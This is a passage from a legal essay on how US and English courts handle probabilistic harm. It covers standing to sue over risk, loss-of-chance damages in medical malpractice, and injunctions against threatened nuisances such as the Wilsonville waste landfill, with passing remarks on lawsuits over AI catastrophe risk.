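Someone who seeks an injunction must still show that the harm is imminent. The strictest modern statement of that requirement is in the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 statute that expanded the government's power to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They regularly spoke to people they expected the government to watch. An appeals court let them sue because it found an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4, and Justice Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending".

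Alito counted five things that would have to happen for the plaintiffs to be harmed. The government would have to target their foreign contacts, use the new statute rather than one of its other powers, get approval from a special surveillance court, succeed in intercepting the contacts' messages, and catch a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. He put no probabilities on these steps, but if each had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. He was especially reluctant to guess what independent decision-makers, such as the surveillance court's judges, would do.

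In a footnote, Alito conceded that the Supreme Court had not always required plaintiffs to show that harm was literally certain. It had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, which may reasonably lead people to spend money to avoid it. He thought the *Clapper* plaintiffs failed that test too.

A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), Justice Thomas wrote for the Court that a future injury is enough for standing if it is "certainly impending" or if there is a "substantial risk" that it will occur. An anti-abortion group had challenged an Ohio law that made it a crime to tell certain lies about political candidates. A congressman had already complained about the group's planned billboard, a state panel had found probable cause to think the group had broken the law, and the group intended to make similar statements in future elections. All nine justices agreed that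 it could sue. The "substantial risk" test must be easier to meet than the "certainly impending" test, but the case does not show by how much, because officials had already begun to apply the law to the group.

### One in 200,000

Neither phrase specifies a number, but some plaintiffs have offered one. The best-known example is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to regulations. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, objected to a rule that allowed new production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. The NRDC's expert expected the rule to cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

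The court at first dismissed the case because the risk to a member in any one year was trivial. It changed its mind after the agency's own expert explained that lifetime risk was the better measure. The pesticide industry's expert put a person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000, and the agency put it at 1 in 129,000. Judge Randolph held that this was enough for standing, inferring that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule.

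If each of *N* people independently runs a risk *p*, the expected number of victims is *N* × *p*, and the chance of at least one victim is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For 500,000 members and the industry's figure of 1 in 200,000, the expected number of cancers is 2.5 and the chance of at least one is about 92%, even though each member has a 99.9995% chance of avoiding cancer. With the agency's figure, the expected number is 3.9 and the chance is 98%. At the industry's figure, a group needs about 139,000 members before at least one cancer is more likely than not, and a local club with 1,000 members would have only a 0.5% chance.

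The formula also depends on the risks being independent. People develop skin cancer separately, so a larger group will contain more victims. If a single disaster would harm either every member or none, the chance that at least one member is harmed equals the chance of the disaster, however many members there are. An organisation that fears a dam failure or a worldwide catastrophe therefore cannot use NRDC's arithmetic to turn a small probability into a large one.

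Randolph expressed no opinion on whether courts should use numbers to decide standing. NRDC then lost on the merits because the international decisions it wanted to enforce were not law that a federal court could apply.

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive the next year in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), although Randolph was again on the panel. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, argued that a federal rule on tyre-pressure warning lights was too weak. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote the opinion. He thought that combining 130,000 remote claims did not help the group, because each was still remote. If a small chance of harm were enough for standing, he warned, "virtually any citizen" could challenge virtually anything an agency did.

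He acknowledged, however, that his court's earlier decisions allowed some suits over increased risk. He read them as requiring both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase included. A rise from 50% to 50.001% would fail the first requirement, and a tenfold rise from one in a billion to one in 100 million would fail the second. He invited Public Citizen to submit figures.

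In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the group's statistician estimated that the rule's weaker trigger for the warning light would add between 1 in 83,000 and 1 in 12,000 to a member's lifetime risk of dying in a crash. That is higher than the risk in the NRDC case, and it implies between 1.6 and 11 deaths across 130,000 members. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge because it found the estimates unreliable. The statistician had included recalled tyres, which tend to fail because of defects and not low pressure. He had also counted the cars in which the group's preferred trigger would turn on the warning light sooner, but ignored the 39% in which it would do so later. The court therefore never decided whether a sound estimate of the same size would have been enough for standing.

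Group statistics became harder to use to establish standing after the Supreme Court decided *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), in which environmental groups challenged federal rules on small timber sales. One member said he had visited many national forests and planned to visit more. Those forests cover more than 190 million acres, and Justice Scalia thought there "may be a chance, but is hardly a likelihood" that the man would come across an affected site. Scalia wrote that accepting a statistical probability that some members would be harmed would "make a mockery of our prior cases", according to the ABA Journal's *Scalia Rejects Standing Based on Affidavit of Frequent Forest Visitor*.

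It is unclear how much of the NRDC decision survives. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, Mank (2011) wrote that his view had changed somewhat since an article he published the year before. One difference between the cases is that nobody knew which members in *Summers* would visit an affected forest, whereas all of NRDC's members live under the same ozone layer. NRDC could have named any of them and proved that person's risk. But a court would then have to find a risk of 1 in 200,000 substantial without counting the risk to the other half a million members.

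### Harms that everyone shares

Federal courts also refuse to hear "generalised grievances", complaints about an abstract harm that the plaintiff shares with the whole public. The standard example is a citizen who sues to make the government obey the law. In his 2007 opinion for the D.C. Circuit, Kavanaugh explained that a harm can affect many people without being a generalised grievance. He quoted Scalia's illustration of a mass accident, in which one victim has a burnt leg and another a burnt arm, and even victims with similar burns are injured separately. Car crashes also injure people individually, so Public Citizen passed this test.

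On that reasoning, the death a plaintiff fears from a catastrophe can count as a personal injury even if the catastrophe would kill everyone else too. This matters for the Hawaii suits over a particle collider and, in *Hunt v. OpenAI*, over ChatGPT. But Kavanaugh refused to treat the risk itself as the injury, partly because everyone in a population receives "the same dose of risk". A plaintiff in such a case should therefore rely on the eventual death and show that it is imminent. Judge Sentelle went further than Kavanaugh and doubted that an organisation could ever sue over an increase in risk that was no different from everyone else's.

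States can establish standing more easily than private plaintiffs. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), Massachusetts challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, arguing that rising seas were submerging its coast. The Supreme Court ruled for the state by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote that states deserve "special solicitude" when courts assess their standing, because they gave up some powers when they joined the Union and because Congress had given Massachusetts a right to challenge the agency's refusal. He also relied on the state's ownership of much of the threatened coastline.

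Regulating American cars would have slowed global warming only slightly, but Stevens thought it was enough that a court order would reduce the danger to some extent. "The risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real," he wrote. That sentence is useful to anyone suing over a remote catastrophe, but Massachusetts also had evidence that the sea had already taken some of its land. Special solicitude hasn't helped states much since. Texas lost on standing in 2023 when it challenged federal immigration policy, and Justice Gorsuch suggested in that case that lower courts leave the idea "on the shelf".

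### Spending money because of a risk

A plaintiff whose future harm is too uncertain may point to money she has already spent to guard against it. The *Clapper* plaintiffs said that they had to travel abroad for conversations they no longer dared to have by telephone. Alito replied that people "cannot manufacture standing" by spending money on a danger that is not certainly impending. Otherwise a plaintiff could lower the standard simply by buying a plane ticket. Colorado's appeals court later used similar reasoning against Edward Smith, who wanted the cost of medical tests. But in his footnote on substantial risk, Alito treated reasonable spending against a serious enough danger as a legitimate response.

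Advocacy groups had a further argument for standing. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a fair-housing organisation sue a landlord whose false statements about vacancies interfered with its counselling service. Many organisations later claimed standing because they had diverted staff and money to oppose the defendant's actions. The Court ended most of these claims in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). In that case, doctors and medical associations that oppose abortion challenged Food and Drug Administration decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The associations said they had spent money on studies, petitions and public education in response.

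Kavanaugh, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against a policy. Otherwise, any group could gain standing to challenge any policy it disliked by spending money to oppose it. He distinguished *Havens* because the landlord's lies had directly damaged a service the organisation already provided. An AI safety group would probably not gain standing by paying for research into a model's dangers or for a campaign against its release.

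### Stolen personal data

Appeals courts also disagree about spending in data-breach cases, where thieves have taken people's personal information but may not have used it. In *Beck v. McDonald* (2017), a laptop with the records of thousands of patients had disappeared from a veterans' hospital in South Carolina. The plaintiffs claimed that 33% of those affected would become victims of identity theft. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, replied that the other two-thirds would suffer no harm, and held that the risk was not substantial. It also gave no weight to what the patients had spent to protect themselves. The Eleventh Circuit took much the same view in *Tsao v. Captiva MVP Restaurant Partners* (2021), where restaurant customers had cancelled their payment cards after a hack.

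Other courts have been more generous, even since *TransUnion*. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), hackers had posted a former employee's bank details and social security number on the dark web, where criminals trade such data. The Third Circuit let her seek damages because the substantial risk of fraud had already caused her distress and expense. It relied on the possibility that Kavanaugh had left open. In *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), the First Circuit likewise counted the time a patient had spent checking her accounts as harm. It let the plaintiffs seek damages but not an injunction, despite the usual advantage of asking for one, because better security at the pharmacy would do nothing about data that thieves already had.

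Courts now agree somewhat more about stolen data that criminals have published. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), the Fourth Circuit let people seek damages if their driving-licence numbers had appeared on the dark web, but not otherwise. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *TransUnion* between alerts that were sent out and alerts that stayed in the files. At the end of 2025, appeals courts still disagreed about whether precautions and worry are enough for standing when the data has not been published, and the Supreme Court had not settled the question.

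### Asking less of standing

Bradley and Young think courts have these difficulties because they expect too much of standing doctrine. Article III does not specify how probable an injury must be, and no numerical threshold would explain the courts' decisions so far.

| Case | Estimated risk to one person | Remedy sought | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) | About 1 in 200,000 over a lifetime | Review of a federal rule | Yes |
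| *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2008) | 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 12,000 over a lifetime | Review of a federal rule | No, because the figures were unreliable |
| Florida voter registration case (2008) | About 2% | Order against a state law | Yes |
| *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) | About 23% in seven months | Damages | No, for those whose alerts stayed in the files |
| *Beck v. McDonald* (2017) | 33%, on the plaintiffs' figures | Damages and an injunction | No |

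Bradley and Young would ask who should decide whether a given probability of injury is enough, rather than how probable an injury must be. Congress has often already said something about that. The statute in *Public Citizen* let any "person adversely affected" by a safety standard challenge it. A court could have asked whether Congress meant that phrase to include motorists who face a slightly higher risk, which would have avoided a second round of argument about commuting times and recalled tyres.

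They also point out that the probability of an injury depends on how a court describes it. The victim of a data breach may have only a small chance of losing money, but she has certainly lost control of her information. They would mostly let the law under which she sues determine which of these harms counts. Courts would address worries about suing too early through the rules on remedies and the doctrine of ripeness, which lets a court put off a dispute that has not developed far enough. *Clapper* would then matter only where a court cannot readily find out whether the policy reaches the plaintiffs.

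This approach has an advantage for people who fear very large harms. The phrase "substantial risk" emphasizes probability, so a 1% chance of a refused car loan and a 1% chance of mass death look alike. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction can also weigh how bad the harm would be and what it would cost to prevent it. But someone would still have to estimate the probability, after both sides had spent money on evidence. A defendant might settle a weak claim to avoid that expense.

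Bradley and Young consider their approach consistent with *TransUnion*, but the majority in that case overrode Congress's decision that the consumers could sue. Bradley and Young also reject the rule that a plaintiff needs separate standing for each remedy, which they regard as a misreading of a 1983 case about police chokeholds. Kavanaugh restated that rule in *TransUnion* and relied on it to treat damages and injunctions separately.

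Their approach would also do little for a plaintiff who sues for negligence before any harm has occurred, since she would get past standing and then lose on the merits. She might even be worse off, because a federal dismissal for lack of standing usually leaves a plaintiff free to try a state court, while a loss on the merits usually ends the matter. Thomas similarly suggested in *TransUnion* that the company may have won a "pyrrhic victory", because state courts could still hear class actions like Ramirez's and defendants might be unable to move them to federal court. Whether a state court would hear such a case depends on the state. Colorado's own standing rule stopped Smith, while California has different rules, which matter to the November 2026 suit against five AI companies.

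## A patient whose cancer was missed: damages for a lost chance of survival

Medical malpractice cases are where American courts have come closest to awarding damages for a probability. In the typical case, a patient is already ill, a careless doctor worsens the odds of survival, and the patient dies. If the patient would probably have died even with good care, the family cannot prove that the doctor caused the death, so under the ordinary rule they recover nothing for it. About half the states now let such families recover part of their loss, in proportion to the chance the doctor destroyed, under a doctrine called loss of chance.

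### Four years of heartburn

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's 2008 decision in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* gives one of the fullest explanations of the doctrine. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama was 42 when he saw Dr Neil Birnbaum for a routine physical in July 1995. His records showed stomach complaints going back to 1988, and he told Birnbaum he had heartburn. He had also smoked and had spent his first 24 years in Korea and Japan, and Birnbaum knew that this history put him at a much higher risk of stomach cancer than most Americans. Birnbaum ordered no tests, diagnosed acid reflux and recommended over-the-counter medicine. He did much the same in 1996, when Matsuyama came back with worse pain. In 1998 a test found a bacterium associated with stomach cancer. Birnbaum had his nurse call in a prescription for the infection but did not order the endoscopy that he knew would confirm or rule out his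 diagnosis of gastritis. In May 1999, when Matsuyama was vomiting and losing weight, Birnbaum finally ordered scans, which showed a two-centimetre mass. Matsuyama died that October, leaving a wife and a young son.

His widow's expert testified that proper tests in 1995 would have found the cancer while it might still have been curable. Doctors usually measure success in treating stomach cancer by the share of patients who survive for five years. Between them, the two sides' experts put that share at 60% to 90% for stage 1, 25% to 50% for stage 2, and under 5% for stage 4, the most advanced. The jury found that Birnbaum had been negligent and that the cancer had been at stage 2 when his negligence began. It put Matsuyama's chance of survival at that time at 37.5%, the midpoint of the experts' range for stage 2.

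On those findings, Matsuyama would probably have died of his cancer even if Birnbaum had tested him in 1995. Chief Justice Marshall nevertheless upheld an award to his family. She wrote that the all-or-nothing rule fails to deter doctors because it frees them of liability whenever a patient's chance of survival is below even, no matter how careless they are. Birnbaum's practice had a contract with Matsuyama's insurer that rewarded its doctors for keeping down the cost of tests, and Birnbaum admitted that such contracts made it difficult to give patients the best care. A doctor with such a contract and no liability for patients with poor odds has a financial reason to skip their tests.

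Some courts had helped such families by relaxing the proof of causation, which Marshall refused to do. She still required the family to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that Birnbaum's negligence caused an injury, but she held that the injury could be the loss of a chance to survive rather than the death itself. Birnbaum's lawyers objected that a statistical chance is speculative. Marshall answered that the size of a probability doesn't determine how confidently it can be estimated, so if the evidence is equally good, a finding of 49% is no more speculative than a finding of 51%.

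### The calculation

Marshall set out the calculation in five steps, which amount to a short formula:

Damages = *V* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁)

*V* is the full amount the family would receive if the doctor had caused the death, *p*₀ is the patient's chance of survival just before the negligence, and *p*₁ is the chance afterwards. In her example, full damages are $600,000 and the negligence cuts the chance of survival from 45% to 15%. The family receives 30% of $600,000, or $180,000.

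Matsuyama's jury valued his death at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of that, or $328,125. It added $160,000 for pain and suffering that the negligence had caused, which courts do not scale down. The trial judge mistakenly did not ask the jury what chance of survival Matsuyama had left after the negligence (*p*₁), so the calculation assumed it was zero, although the testimony put it somewhere between zero and 5%. At 5%, the award would have been $284,375. Marshall let the larger sum stand because the defendants had not objected to the omission at trial.

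The table below assumes that full damages are $1 million and that the negligence destroys the patient's whole chance of survival.

| Chance of survival before the negligence | All-or-nothing rule | Proportional damages in every case | Usual practice where courts accept loss of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 70% | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |

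The family of a patient who had exactly even odds of survival receives nothing under the all-or-nothing rule, because the preponderance standard requires more than 50%. The last column differs from the one before it because courts generally award proportional damages only to plaintiffs who cannot meet that standard. A family that can meet it still recovers in full.

Pressman would award $700,000 to the family of the patient who lost a 70% chance, and the arithmetic supports that figure. Suppose ten patients each lose a 30% chance of survival. On average, three of them would have lived, and proportional damages cost the doctors $3 million, the value of three lives. If ten patients each lose a 70% chance, seven would have lived on average, but the doctors pay $10 million, the value of ten lives. Courts that scale damages below 50% and award them in full above it therefore charge careless doctors,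 on average, for more harm than they cause.

The patient's original odds do not always decide which rule applies. In *Renzi v. Paredes*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2008) decided alongside *Matsuyama*, negligent doctors had cut a breast cancer patient's chance of survival from 58% to 30%. Of 100 such patients, 42 would die with good care and 70 with bad care, so the bad care accounts for 28 of the 70 deaths, or 40%. That is consistent with the jury's finding that the doctors did not cause the death. The court allowed damages for the lost chance. Under the state's model jury instruction, *Loss of Chance*, jurors may hold a doctor liable for the death or the lost chance, but not both.

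### Joseph King and the Herskovits case

The idea that a lost chance is a loss in its own right owes much to Joseph King, a law professor who published an article on causation and chance in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1981. King thought courts were confusing what caused a loss with what the loss was. He described a patient with a 30% chance of recovery whose doctor fails to find the cancer until it is inoperable. Although the patient cannot prove that he would otherwise have recovered, he can prove that the doctor deprived him of a 30% chance of recovery.

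King also argued that the all-or-nothing rule gives careless doctors the benefit of an uncertainty they created, since nobody can find out how the patient would have responded to prompt treatment. He warned that judges who dislike the rule's results will be tempted to distort other rules to avoid them. A New York appeals court had arguably done so in 1974, when it upheld full damages of $55,000 for the death of a patient whose chance of survival had been at best 40%, according to the family's expert.

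King's article soon influenced the Washington Supreme Court's decision in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound* (1983). In 1974, Leslie Herskovits complained of a persistent cough to a Group Health doctor, who prescribed cough medicine. An outside doctor later suspected lung cancer, and a procedure confirmed it in June 1975. Herskovits died in 1977. The outside doctor testified that Herskovits would have had a 39% chance of living five years in December 1974 if the cancer had been at stage 1 then, and that his chance was 25% by June 1975.

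Six of the nine justices let his widow's claim proceed, but no opinion won five votes, as the Washington Supreme Court later noted. Justice Dore, joined by one colleague, would have let a jury decide, on weaker evidence than usual, whether the delay caused the death. Justice Pearson, joined by three others, quoted King at length and treated the lost chance itself as the injury. Most courts that accept the doctrine now follow Pearson's approach, as Marshall did in *Matsuyama*.

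Justice Brachtenbach dissented because he did not think statistics alone could prove what happened to one man, and he gave an example about cabs that resembles Leggatt's blue bus. He wanted evidence about Herskovits himself that placed him among the 14 patients in 100 whom an earlier diagnosis would have saved. The available evidence pointed the other way, since the tumour's position made surgery harder than usual. Brachtenbach's objection is a good answer to Dore, who was asking what caused the death, but it is weaker against Pearson, who was asking about the patient's odds, which statistics do measure.

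The justices' two theories also lead to different awards. Under the formula in *Matsuyama*, Herskovits's family would receive 39% − 25%, or 14%, of full damages. Almost all courts subtract this way, and recent drafts of the American Law Institute's Restatement endorse the method. Pressman and a few other scholars would instead base the award on the probability that the delay caused the death. The delay raised the risk of death from 61% to 75%, so that probability is 14/75, or about 19%.

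Of 100 patients with Herskovits's odds, 61 would die within five years if diagnosed promptly and 75 would die after the delay, so the delay kills 14. If each of the 75 bereaved families receives 14% of full damages, the doctors pay for only 10.5 deaths. To pay for all 14, they would have to give each family 14/75, or about 19%. Subtraction produces the right total only if the 25 survivors also collect 14% each. On Pearson's theory perhaps they should, because they lost the same chance as everyone else. But in nearly every case that plaintiffs have won, the patient had died or suffered lasting damage, so the final harm seems to matter more in practice than Pearson's definition of the injury implies. Pressman therefore thinks that courts are really awarding damages for the chance that the doctor caused the death.

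### Gregg v. Scott

The best-known decision refusing damages for a lost chance of survival is the House of Lords' *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). Malcolm Gregg showed his doctor a lump under his left arm, and Dr Scott told him that it was fatty tissue. It was a lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The mistake delayed treatment by nine months. The cancer spread during that time, and the delay cut Gregg's chance of surviving ten years free of disease from 42% to 25%. The trial judge found that Scott had been negligent but dismissed the claim because prompt treatment would probably not have cured Gregg. The House of Lords upheld that result by three votes to two.

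Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, thought the law already deals with gaps in our knowledge of causes through the burden of proof. He considered making defendants pay for harm they had only possibly caused so radical a change that it should be left to Parliament. Baroness Hale pointed out that defendants could use the proposed rule too. If a claimant could recover 40% of the damages when there was a 40% chance that the defendant caused the harm, a defendant who was 60% likely to have caused it would ask to pay only 60%. Many injured people who now recover in full would then receive less. American courts have mostly avoided this by applying the doctrine only in the plaintiff's favour, though that is hard to justify on principle.

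Lord Nicholls, dissenting, called the rule "irrational and indefensible", because a patient who loses a 45% chance of recovery has lost something as real as one who loses a 55% chance. English courts had also awarded damages for lost chances in other settings for almost a century. In 1911 a woman won damages because the organisers of a beauty contest had not told her about her interview in time, although nobody could say whether she would have won a prize. A client whose solicitor misses the deadline for a lawsuit can likewise recover damages based on the suit's chance of success, so English lawyers pay for some lost chances that doctors do not. In Washington State, where doctors do pay for lost chances, a dissenting judge later complained that the law was unfair in the other direction, because clients who sue their lawyers must prove an actual loss.

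Scott's lawyers argued that a statistical chance has no value. If 42 patients in 100 survive and nobody can tell whether Gregg would have been one of them, they said, any award based on percentages will give him too much or too little. Nicholls admitted that the logic was "impeccable" but rejected the argument. He said that statistics were often the only evidence available, and that nobody knew how Gregg would have responded to prompt treatment because Scott's negligence had prevented it. The defence also warned of the cost to the National Health Service. Nicholls thought the size of that cost was speculative, and he would have limited claims to the significant loss of a reasonable prospect, such as when a 1 in 4 chance is eliminated.

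### How many states accept it

A 2015 survey that Pressman cites found that 24 states had adopted some version of the doctrine, 17 had rejected it, four had deferred the question and five had not addressed it. His own list of 24 omits Oregon, whose Supreme Court accepted the doctrine in 2017 in *Smith v. Providence Health & Services*. The plaintiff had suffered a stroke and alleged that negligent care had deprived him of a 33% chance of a much better outcome. In 2020, North Carolina's highest court refused to adopt the doctrine. That leaves about 25 states in favour and 17 or 18 against, depending on how the survey classified Oregon.

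Judges who reject the doctrine usually say either that it weakens the proof of causation or that legislators should decide whether to adopt it. Ohio's highest court gave the first reason in 1971, predicting that a looser rule would do "more injustice than justice", but it changed its mind in 1996. The North Carolina court said the decision belonged to legislators. After Michigan's highest court accepted the doctrine in 1990, the state's legislature barred recovery for a lost chance unless the chance had been greater than 50%. Maryland's court kept its earlier refusal in 2022 because it saw no sufficient reason to overturn a precedent. In 2020, Hawaii's court called the idea of a lost chance as an injury "incongruous", but said that plaintiffs did not need it because Hawaii's test only requires them to show that the negligence was a substantial factor in the harm.

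How much a family receives can therefore depend entirely on where the patient lived. In a state that follows the all-or-nothing rule, the jury's findings would have left Matsuyama's widow and son with nothing for his death.

### Why courts confine it to doctors

Courts have seldom extended the doctrine to other kinds of personal injury. In *Marder v. G.D. Searle*, for example, the federal judge did not apply it to a woman whose contraceptive device had raised her risk of a disease she later developed. There are older exceptions. In 1962 a federal appeals court held a shipowner liable after a sailor fell overboard, because the ship's master had not attempted a rescue that had a reasonable possibility of success.

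Marshall expressly limited *Matsuyama* to medical malpractice. Her most persuasive reason is that a patient goes to a doctor to improve her chances, and the doctor takes on a duty to do what he reasonably can for them. A motorist or a manufacturer owes strangers reasonable care, but has not promised to improve their prospects. The ship's master fits this explanation because he was responsible for his crew.

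She also relied on the quality of medical evidence. Doctors routinely collect survival rates and use them to choose treatments, so the figures exist independently of any lawsuit. Massachusetts courts had rejected similar claims decades earlier, partly because no expert could say what the patient's chances had been. But other kinds of cases can also have good statistics. The figures for the woman's risk in *Marder* were about as precise as the testimony about Matsuyama's chances. The appeals court in the sailor's case, by contrast, had no survival tables.

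Marshall gave two further reasons. Many patients already have less than even odds when they first see a doctor, so the all-or-nothing rule is unusually harmful in medicine, and patients are less able than doctors to prevent the harm. Much the same could be said of workers who breathe a chemical their employer chose. Pressman argues that nobody has found a convincing reason to stop at medicine and that courts should therefore apply proportional damages to every tort. Some judges agree that there is no clear place to stop, so they would rather not allow proportional damages even in medical cases.

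Someone seeking proportional damages from an AI developer would have difficulty relying on either of Marshall's main reasons, because a developer has usually made no such undertaking to the people its models may endanger, and there are no survival rates for an AI catastrophe.

### A lost chance and a risk of future harm

Cutting a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25% is mathematically the same as raising the risk of death from 61% to 75%, but the law treats the two differently if the death has not happened. Herskovits was dead when his widow's case reached the court, and the uncertainty was about what had killed him. By contrast, a healthy worker who has breathed asbestos may never fall ill. Loss of chance makes it easier to prove who is responsible for a harm, but it does not usually help someone who has yet to suffer one.

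Although Nicholls sided with Gregg, he wrote that his approach would not allow claims based simply on exposure to a substance that might cause disease years later. It applied only to a patient who was already ill and whose doctor had a duty to treat that illness.

Living patients can win damages for a lost chance, but usually because the bad outcome has already occurred. In the Washington Supreme Court's *Mohr v. Grantham* (2011), Linda Mohr had survived a stroke and was permanently disabled. She alleged that negligent treatment had reduced her chance of avoiding the disability, and the court extended *Herskovits* to her claim. Gregg had endured painful treatment, but he sought compensation for a reduced chance of living ten years, and he was still alive. If he went on to live that long, the award would have compensated him for a harm that never occurred.

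A 2017 Nebraska case, *Cohan v. Medical Imaging Consultants*, shows how much timing can matter. There was evidence that negligence had raised a patient's risk of cancer recurring from 30% to 75%, but the cancer had not come back. The court rejected the claim, partly because Nebraska does not recognise loss of chance. If the cancer had returned before the trial, the probability that negligence caused the recurrence would have been (75 − 30)/75, or 60%. Pressman points out that this meets the ordinary standard of proof, so a jury could have awarded full damages for the recurrence without any special doctrine.

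That patient would have done better to wait than to take 45% of the damages at once, provided that the law let her sue later. Often it may not, because the deadline for suing can pass before the disease returns. In a second article, in 1998, King opposed paying for harms that had not yet occurred and proposed changing the deadlines so that patients could sue once the harm appeared. In *Matsuyama*, Marshall left open whether a patient could recover damages before then. Indiana's highest court had already allowed this in *Alexander v. Scheid* (2000), where it measured the patient's loss by the reduction in her life expectancy.

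## A waste dump and a glacial lake: orders to prevent threatened harm

Courts usually award damages for a lost chance after the patient has died or suffered lasting harm, but judges have long accepted that they may issue an injunction to forbid an activity before it hurts anyone. English lawyers call such an order a quia timet injunction, from the Latin for "because he fears". American plaintiffs usually seek one under the law of nuisance, where lawyers call the feared interference an anticipatory or prospective nuisance. The plaintiff's main difficulty is showing that the harm is likely enough. An Illinois village succeeded in 1981 in a case against a chemical landfill. A Peruvian farmer who sued a German power company failed to show this in 2025, although the court agreed with him on much of the law.

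### Seven trenches above a coal mine

SCA Services began burying chemical waste at Wilsonville, Illinois, in 1977. Its landfill covered about 130 acres, 90 of them inside the village limits, and lay above a coal mine that had closed in 1954. Miners had removed about half the coal and left the rest as pillars to support the roof. SCA filled seven trenches, each about 15 feet deep, with steel drums and some paper bags. These containers held arsenic, mercury, solid cyanide and PCBs (toxic chemicals then common in electrical equipment). The state's environmental agency had licensed the site and had issued 185 permits for particular deliveries by the start of the trial.

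The village sued in April 1977, and the county and its farm bureau joined the suit. In such a suit, private plaintiffs must usually show special injury, meaning harm different in kind from the public's, but public bodies need not. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered SCA to stop, dig up everything it had buried, remove the contaminated soil and restore the land. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the whole order in *The Village of Wilsonville et al. v. SCA Services, Inc* (1981).

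Nobody had proved that chemicals from the trenches had reached the groundwater. A team from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that samples taken around the site looked the same as those taken before the first delivery. Clark gave this finding little weight because two of the monitoring wells were 650 feet apart and the former site manager admitted that nobody had yet tested the samples for cyanide. The plaintiffs therefore relied on experts to show that the waste would escape.

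Part of the dispute was about the soil. Beneath the trenches lay 10 to 15 feet of dense glacial till, and SCA's case depended on liquid moving through it very slowly. The state agency suggested a permeability of 1 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres per second for such sites. SCA's engineer had measured permeabilities fairly close to that before the site opened, but his later samples, from near the bottoms of the trenches, were 9 to 14 times higher. A geologist who testified for SCA found values between 10 and 700 times the suggested figure.

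The ground was also sinking. Nolan Augenbaugh, who chaired a mining engineering department at the University of Missouri, had photographed cracks in a wheat field about half a mile from the site. He had a trench dug across them and poured green dye into a crack ten feet away, which ran into the trench within 25 minutes. If the ground under the landfill cracked in the same way, he testified, chemicals could seep into the groundwater. Water could also fill the landfill's trenches until they overflowed, which the witnesses called the "bathtub effect". A federal mining engineer said the ground sinks, on average, about 40 years after a mine closes. For this mine, that would have been around 1994, so the cracks had come early. SCA's experts replied that any sinking would be shallow and that engineers could repair it.

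The evidence about explosions was weaker. Arthur Zahalsky, a biochemist, thought air would reach the chemicals and they would then be likely to burn, explode or give off poisonous gas. Under cross-examination he could not write out the reaction, and he did not know when it would happen or how large it would be. SCA's leading expert, a pharmacologist, considered such a reaction impossible because the site kept the chemicals confined. But he had also wrongly said there was no groundwater under the site to contaminate.

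### How probable the disaster had to be

SCA argued that a court may stop an activity only if there is a "dangerous probability" of injury. Clark accepted this rule. He quoted William Prosser, a leading American scholar of torts, who had written that courts may restrain an activity when it is "highly probable" that it will lead to a nuisance. If the possibility is "merely uncertain or contingent", the plaintiff may have to wait and sue after the nuisance occurs. Clark found it highly probable that the waste would escape and contaminate the air, water or ground.

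He did not put a number on this. Zahalsky and a colleague had called an explosion "entirely possible", which is weaker than highly probable. But the plaintiffs needed only one of several things to go wrong. If explosion, seepage, subsidence and overflow each had a 30% chance of releasing the waste, independently of the others, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The dangers at Wilsonville were not independent, since sinking ground would also make seepage and overflow more likely, so the chance would be lower than 76% even if each danger had a 30% chance of releasing the waste. In *Clapper*, by contrast, five things all had to happen before the government overheard the plaintiffs. A plaintiff who can point to several separate routes to a disaster has a better case than one whose fear depends on a long chain of events.

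The village also had advantages that someone suing over risk alone would lack. SCA did not contest on appeal that dust, smells and spills from its lorries already interfered with the residents' use of their property. Clark said that dust and smells would not by themselves have justified closing the site, but because of them he could treat the nuisance as present and only the worst damage as prospective. There was also evidence that SCA's representatives had told the village board that they would not bury toxic materials. The court did not defer to the state's permits because the state had relied on inaccurate data from SCA when it issued them.

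The EPA asked the court to consider a less drastic remedy than digging up the waste, because heavy machinery might break the drums and cause the fires and gas releases that the residents feared. The agency suggested a watertight cap, sumps to collect any liquid, and wells to detect leaks. Clark found it ironic that the agency defended the site by citing dangers that the residents had given as reasons to close it. That irony was a poor reason to reject the EPA's concern, because an order that might itself release the waste needs a stronger justification. His better answer was that none of the agency's suggestions dealt with the mine beneath the site.

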